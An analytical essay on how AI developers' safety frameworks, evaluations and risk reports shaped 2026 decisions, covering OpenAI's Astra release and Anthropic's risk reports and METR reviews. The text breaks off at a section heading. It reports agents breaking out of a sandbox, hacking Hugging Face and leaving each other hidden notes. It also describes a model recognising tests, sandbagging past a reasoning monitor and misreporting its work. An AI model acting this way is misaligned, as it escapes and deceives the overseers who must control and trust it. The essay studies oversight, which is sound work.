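Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that December against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that took the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had put a number on how much risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

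These grades are based on documents, and a company could do more or less than it writes down. Some practices from aviation may also not suit a technology with so short a track record. But the missing pause thresholds matter most here, because without one a company can respond to any result by adding safeguards and carrying on.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) distinguishes what the April 2025 version of the framework demands from what it only encourages or allows. The framework calls for evaluations of only a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue. It encourages OpenAI to deploy models whose capabilities fall just short of the High threshold, and it allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. It also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably risky model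 without similar safeguards.

This kind of reading shows only what OpenAI's leaders could do without breaking their own rules. A board with wide discretion may still use it carefully, so to judge what the leaders will do, we have to look at what happened when test results were inconvenient.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them even when they were angry, deluded or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

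OpenAI described its decision to release the new version in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and so no measurement to support their concern. It released the model based on the good results and later called this the wrong choice.

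The user trial probably informed the decision, since poor ratings might well have stopped the release. But people tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery could have raised its ratings. The testers' unease was better evidence, but it did not change the decision.

None of the framework's thresholds applied, because flattery isn't one of the dangers it tracks. OpenAI responded by changing how it approves launches. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

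### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the reason given in the new policy: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

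Anthropic's other reasons were that evaluations often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to regular risk reports and public goals for safety. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

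The argument about competitors has some merit. If five companies are racing and the most careful one stops, the other four are as dangerous as before, and the careful one has less influence over them. But the same argument applies to every alarming result as long as there are competitors. It is strongest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most likely to cut corners on safety.

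Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold was supposed to set off that alarm. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause also makes other companies' promises less credible. Such a promise has little effect until pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its own before anyone outside the company had seen it tested.

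In the company's defence, it changed the rule openly. A company that leaves a promise in its policy but expects to break it has a strong incentive to find that its models are just below the threshold. Regulators who read the new policy at least know not to count on the company to pause unilaterally.

Two months later Anthropic restricted a model anyway. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, including Apple, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). Anthropic stated in the model's system card, which describes its testing, that the scaling policy had not required the restriction. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

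Test results seem to have changed who got Mythos Preview, though no rule required the change. This reflects well on Anthropic's judgement, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they can't infer from the decision what Anthropic will do with the next model.

### Astra, from the first warning to release

OpenAI reached its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026, just after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing for release, wasn't involved.

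On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at this threshold while it worked out safeguards. The actual pause was narrower, because Astra work that already met the new requirements could continue.

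On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework because the risks now required a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before the disclosure, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

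The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. At launch, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions; approved defenders were to get access later.

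### The argument for releasing a Critical model

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents OpenAI's case and doesn't play down what the model can do. Working without expert guidance, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took control of the computer running it. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

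OpenAI could have argued against the Critical rating because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and this case involved only two. It could also have cited tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, which saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In those tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of the threshold, which is good evidence that it didn't adjust the finding to suit the launch, although a reputation for having the most powerful model can also help sell it.

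The rest of the argument is about safeguards, because the framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could lead to serious harm. A criminal could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against criminals. Astra alone refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore added classifiers that block dangerous answers, reviews of suspicious accounts and limits on access. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit with standard access, compared with 92% with the access meant for approved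 defenders. Four outside firms looked for serious ways around the protections and found none. OpenAI found several in its own searches and added fixes for them.

The evidence on unauthorised actions is harder to interpret. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and left a tempting target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued it in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But a model that makes no attempt in, say, 300 tests could still have a true rate as high as 1%, or 10,000 attempts in a million similar tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

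Astra may also have detected that OpenAI was testing it. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, its written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol there, but some of that improvement could be due to Astra behaving better when it detects a possible test. Even a real halving of incidents would leave the expected harm unchanged if each incident with Astra, the more capable model, did twice the damage.

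OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did this without being told to, though it had no evidence that Astra would. This matters for the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because a model that hid its abilities could produce those results too. It hardly matters for the cyber rating, which was already the highest.

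The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would succeed.

The system card presents this evidence and concludes that the safeguards are sufficient. A longer, unpublished report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. Readers can check many of the individual results, but not how the group weighed them or how much remaining risk it was willing to accept.

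### A second pause and a model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Around the same time, it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

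On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones and that OpenAI had been aiming to launch it in October. In internal tests, it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

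Deception was one of the problems that OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch after the GPT-4o episode. In 2025 the company had released a model that some testers distrusted, because the measurements were good. This time researchers raised concerns, the tests supported them, and the model stayed inside the company. (It would have been a more exact test of the promise if the tests had looked fine.)

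Academics welcomed the decision but not the way OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's agreed with withholding the model but pointed out that nobody could tell from the published information how likely it was to cause harm.

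OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI was already working on models it expected to be more capable. By late November it was rolling out a GPT-6.2 model in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and after Sam Altman, its chief executive, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Holding back a minor upgrade at that moment could reflect either caution or a wish to appear cautious. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch and publicly described its product's faults, which companies don't do lightly.

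In November OpenAI added reviews at earlier points. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before a major training run continues, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". That same month, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its work from inside the company.

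Earlier reviews should help, because a company has usually committed less by then. Their effect will depend on how often models fail them and what OpenAI does when that happens.

### What evaluations triggered and what incidents triggered

OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026, and only some of the changes followed from an assessment:

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Trigger | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
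| June–July | Postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks | US government concerns | Timing |
| By 20 July | Paused staff access to a model built for long tasks | Incidents in internal use | Internal access, safeguards |
| July–August | Paused some training for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Timing, safeguards |
| From 7 August | Stopped Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Evaluation | Timing, safeguards |
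| September | Restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions | Evaluation | Access |
| 20 September–1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its top models | Incident | Timing, safeguards |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Evaluation | Whether to release |

The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. On 18 August OpenAI listed both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it wrote that the pause had followed the incident. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The order in which OpenAI introduced the measures helps a little. It restricted running code in its research systems immediately after the incident, weeks before anyone had rated Astra. It began requiring automated monitoring of every use of Astra with tools on 7 August, at the same time as the finding.

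On this evidence, incidents did more than evaluations to stop training, though evaluations did more to shape releases. That isn't reassuring about the evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's tests missed the failures that led it to pause staff access in July. No test result warned the company that its agents were about to break into Hugging Face either, and it discovered both problems through the harm they caused.

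The two kinds of trigger overlap because OpenAI turned incidents into tests. It built new evaluations from the failures in July, and it based the tempting-target test for Astra on the Hugging Face incident. Some of the checks that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may also have come from incidents, in which case an earlier incident helped stop its release.

OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for a different reason again. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the US government had raised concerns about cybersecurity, so OpenAI was responding to a risk assessment made outside the company.

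### Whether Astra's release was ever in doubt

On one reading, the Astra assessment worked as intended. OpenAI found a danger, announced it before being certain, and interrupted valuable work. It then trained the model to refuse more, extended its monitoring to public users, and kept the most dangerous functions from most users. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays". If the tests had found nothing new, it would presumably have released Astra sooner and with fewer restrictions, so by the counterfactual test the assessment informed the timing, safeguards and access.

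On the other reading, OpenAI was always going to release Astra and used the system card to explain a choice it had already made. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported three days after the first warning, when the safeguards were still unfinished, that the company would eventually release the model. The public learned on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI also wrote many of the detailed security requirements after 7 August, while it was trying to meet them, and its own leadership decided that it had met them.

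Both readings can be right, because they concern different decisions. Under the framework, a Critical finding raises the standard of protection but was never meant to prevent release. However dangerous Astra had turned out to be, OpenAI could have kept adding safeguards until its leaders were satisfied. OpenAI's announcement that it would eventually release the model is consistent with this, and may have meant only that the company expected to solve the problem.

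A bad result for the safeguards or for the model's own behaviour might have stopped the release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed on similar grounds, suggests that OpenAI would not have launched Astra on 3 September if it had gone for the tempting target as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But OpenAI would have found it much harder to give up Astra, a new generation of model on which it had already spent months, than GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to a model it was already selling.

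In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests designed to trick it, but did not give the refusal rate below which it would have held the model back.

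## Whether AI companies' risk reports support their conclusions

OpenAI argued for Astra's release in a system card, a document about a single model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which cover all its models, including those that only its own staff use. The first regular one, *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers four dangers. Anthropic's models might sabotage the organisations that use them, automate research fast enough to upset the balance of power, help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, or help a better-equipped group create a new one.

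For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, and then rates the remaining risk. In February it rated the risk from automated research "very low", from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and from new weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society. Because the ratings are words rather than probabilities, two readers can agree that a risk is "very low" when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million.

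### How Anthropic builds a rating

Anthropic structures its argument about sabotage as a safety case, in which evidence supports smaller claims, and those support the main claim that the risk is very low. The four main supporting claims are that training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that tests found none in Claude Opus 4.6 (then Anthropic's most capable model), that the model couldn't have hidden them from the tests, and that it couldn't carry out a complicated secret plan under monitoring. Anthropic then argues that each of eight ways sabotage could happen, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company, adds little risk.

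These claims aren't independent. In a hypothetical example, training has a 5% chance of producing dangerous goals, the tests would miss them 20% of the time, and monitoring would then fail 10% of the time, so the chance of successful sabotage is 0.1%. But a model that is good at hiding things may fool both the tests and the monitors. If those two failure rates rise to 90% and 50%, the chance of sabotage is 2.25%, more than 20 times as high, even though the chance of dangerous goals is still 5%. Anthropic accepted in its next report that if its models had strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on that report.

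The much shorter argument about automated research was that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher and therefore couldn't automate research, so the risk was very low.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

Engineers disagree about whether safety cases make anything safer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have caught the design flaws behind the fire but was full of errors. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the people writing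 the safety case thought they were documenting something everybody already knew.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the form itself encourages this, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could be dangerous instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that BAE did the work badly, and that an explicit argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on software safety, want authors to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. A hard search would answer much of Leveson's objection, but the authors have the least reason to do one. METR has done a lot of the searching for defeaters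 in Anthropic's reports.

### METR's review of the sabotage argument

METR began with a pilot, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's claim that two earlier models posed a very low but not negligible risk. METR cautioned at the time that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR broadly agreed with the same rating for Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. It agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight ways that sabotage could happen and mostly agreed on the other three. But it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from the tests, which affects many other parts of the argument. Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. Anthropic also hadn't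 said how often a model would have to misbehave before it took this as a sign of dangerous goals.

Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true ability was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered problems.

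METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is a little like pointing to the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. Those weeks are decent evidence against a dramatic new ability, since some user would probably have noticed it, but they do little to rule out a model that behaves well until it gets a better opportunity to misbehave.

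### Sixteen answers about automated research

In May, METR was much more critical of the argument about automated research. By then, Anthropic's test results were no longer reassuring. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. In another, the designer had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. A score above 0.6 doesn't prove that the model has the ability, so Anthropic could reasonably look for other evidence. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

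The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. METR obtained the questions and criticized the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

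The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 1% or at 49%. A 49% chance of replacing researchers within three months would not be a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a number.

The survey's wording would also tend to push answers in one direction, though METR considered this a minor problem. The title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

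Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who didn't believe the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this miscount as a significant issue. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

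METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up was flawed because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, and some of the other 11 may also have misread the question.

Even a well-worded survey of 16 people would miss a lot. If 10% of the technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five. Staff opinion may also be wrong. METR's trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.

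In the survey, staff said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a vague task for a week or judge what mattered most to the organisation, which supports the claim that it couldn't replace them. But their median estimate was that it had made them 100% more productive. This is relevant to another of METR's objections, that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people chose the direction, progress could still be dangerously fast.

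METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

### Higher ratings in August and a review in October

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment, the category it previously called sabotage, from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

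The August report also undermined one of February's ratings. Anthropic had listed filters that block help with biological weapons among the protections on its strongest models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that a large body of contractor work had run without these filters for eleven months, until April 2026. It hadn't noticed this when it wrote the February report. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for known weapons, though not above low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

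METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test whether the argument was coherent but not whether the company had left out inconvenient evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing.

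Mowshowitz thought "low" was about the right risk rating but found several of Anthropic's arguments for it weak. For example, Anthropic reasons that a model plotting something serious would have to think about it so often that monitoring would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replies that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also objects to treating the eight kinds of sabotage as a sample of everything that could go wrong, because Anthropic had designed its defences with those eight in mind. He writes that at several points Anthropic concedes a version of his objection but keeps its conclusion.

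In one place, though, Anthropic thought its claims together supported a risk rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it was less certain than before.

### When AI doubled the pace of research

The August report also dealt with a threshold for research speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold is met when the company observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to causes such as faster growth in computing power.

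Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached this point, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident of this than before. The private version of its report, which METR read, put it closer still. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup had plausibly passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is equally true of 1.1.

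In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give an early warning.

The same day, METR released its own estimate of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which included about 15 interviews and took eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress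 since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.8. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on how you read the definition. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it does, since the overall pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have insisted that AI must account for the whole doubling.

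Anthropic didn't do that. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows its statements through the filings for its planned share sale, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supplies an earlier estimate from a system card:

| 2026 | Document | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Risk report, public version | Below 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above |
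| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met |

In the last of these, Anthropic said that it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is consistent with the previous day's system card, which covered only one model. The definition allows for expected progress, and waiting for proof would delay a warning. But outsiders are even less able to check a company's expectations than its measurements. METR's report may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic had already told investors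 that the threshold was close.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Because computing power also drives progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put the required speed-up at about 12 times.

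### What follows from crossing the threshold

Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so crossing the threshold didn't by itself stop any training. The company had written in the February report that if it became less sure that its models couldn't automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. It had also argued that because its models couldn't dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, they didn't need the protections it recommends for the whole industry. It can hardly use that argument now, though those protections are only recommendations.

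Anthropic mainly needs a new argument. In February it could say that the risk was very low because its model wasn't capable enough. A company whose AI is doubling the pace of research has to show instead that its models have no dangerous goals and that its safeguards would catch any model that did. Those claims are harder to support, and METR already had doubts about some of them in March.

### Evidence that readers can't see

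METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of what led to it. Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR read all five redacted passages in the sabotage report and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies, noted the few places where redacted information was important.

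Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because a faster race is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to give warning of. But the best evidence that a company has sped up its research will often show how it did so, and a rival could use that information. Companies will therefore have the strongest case for withholding evidence when outsiders most need it.

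A reader who has only the public figures could reasonably settle on 1.4 instead of 2. METR saw much more, but it acknowledges that a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Cotra (2026) had warned against this situation in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that companies' safety claims were too vague to verify, and that investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, which they can't easily share in private. Outside scientists, who don't profit from going faster, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

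Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. A company that had to publish everything might refuse to let investigators in, and a heavily redacted report is better than none. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

The wording of the August report is harder to excuse. Telling the public that the speed-up had plausibly passed a factor of two would have helped rivals very little, and it would have changed how people read the statement that it hadn't.

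### False, poorly supported or fixed in advance

A risk report can reach a false conclusion, reach a true one on poor evidence, or present one the company would have reached whatever the evidence showed. By Anthropic's later account, its February rating for known weapons was false because it assumed protections that weren't fully in place. Its August statement that research hadn't doubled in speed may also have been false, but the estimates of the speedup were too close to twofold to be sure.

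The February rating for automated research is the clearest case of poor support. METR thought the rating was correct but the argument for it was inadequate. The weak argument matters even though nothing went wrong, because Anthropic could have used the same survey for a more dangerous model and reported the same result. The published report included the survey's result, that none of the 16 people thought the model met the threshold, but not the questions. METR found most of the survey's faults only because Anthropic sent it the questions.

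The slanted survey and the one-sided follow-up look like motivated reasoning, but the record doesn't show that Anthropic fixed its conclusions in advance. It raised several ratings, disclosed an embarrassing gap in its filters, and declared that it had met a threshold when it could have argued that it hadn't.

However, a rating can change without affecting what the company does. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly, although it had just rated its models as riskier. By late September, Anthropic had reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. Cotra links the slowdown to the summer's series of incidents.

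## Fixing the decision rule before the result is known

A decision rule specifies, before a test's result is known, which action will follow each possible result. When a test of Claude Opus 4.6 came out just on the wrong side of its cut-off, Anthropic turned to other evidence, mainly its staff survey. A decision rule would have settled the next step in advance.

Writing the decision rule first matters because people can usually find a favourable result if they choose where to look afterwards. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests by luck. If the company names the deciding test in advance, the model has a 5% chance of being approved. If the company instead picks the test it finds most convincing after seeing the results, there is a 46% chance that it will have at least one pass to pick from. This can happen without dishonesty, because there is usually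 a decent argument for whichever test came out well.

A company with a written rule can still choose not to act on a bad result, but it has to break or change the rule to do so, and can't just decide that the result meant something else.

### Evidence from heart trials and psychology

Large US heart trials allow a rough comparison of results before and after researchers began fixing the decision rule in advance. From about 2000, researchers registered these trials in advance on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and named the primary outcome, the measurement that would decide whether the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance,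 while all 25 published later had been. The share that found a significant benefit fell from 57% (17 trials) to 8% (2 trials).

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present one of those improvements as the main result, the success rate might have stayed close to the rate in the earlier trials.

Other things changed at the same time, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. About half of the earlier trials in the paper's list measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving anyone's life. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. This difference doesn't explain the whole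 drop, because successes also fell among the trials that measured illness or death, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Psychology has a stricter version called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. They suggest that the format reduces false positives and the pressure to bury negative results. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they already doubt, which would widen the gap.

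Registration alone doesn't always have this effect. In one comparison, 193 preregistered psychology studies were no less likely to report positive results than 193 similar unregistered ones. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered trials did. Perhaps registered reports work better because the journal has promised to publish whatever the result is. An AI company can register its tests without committing to what it will do about the results, which is harder.

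### The parts of a usable rule

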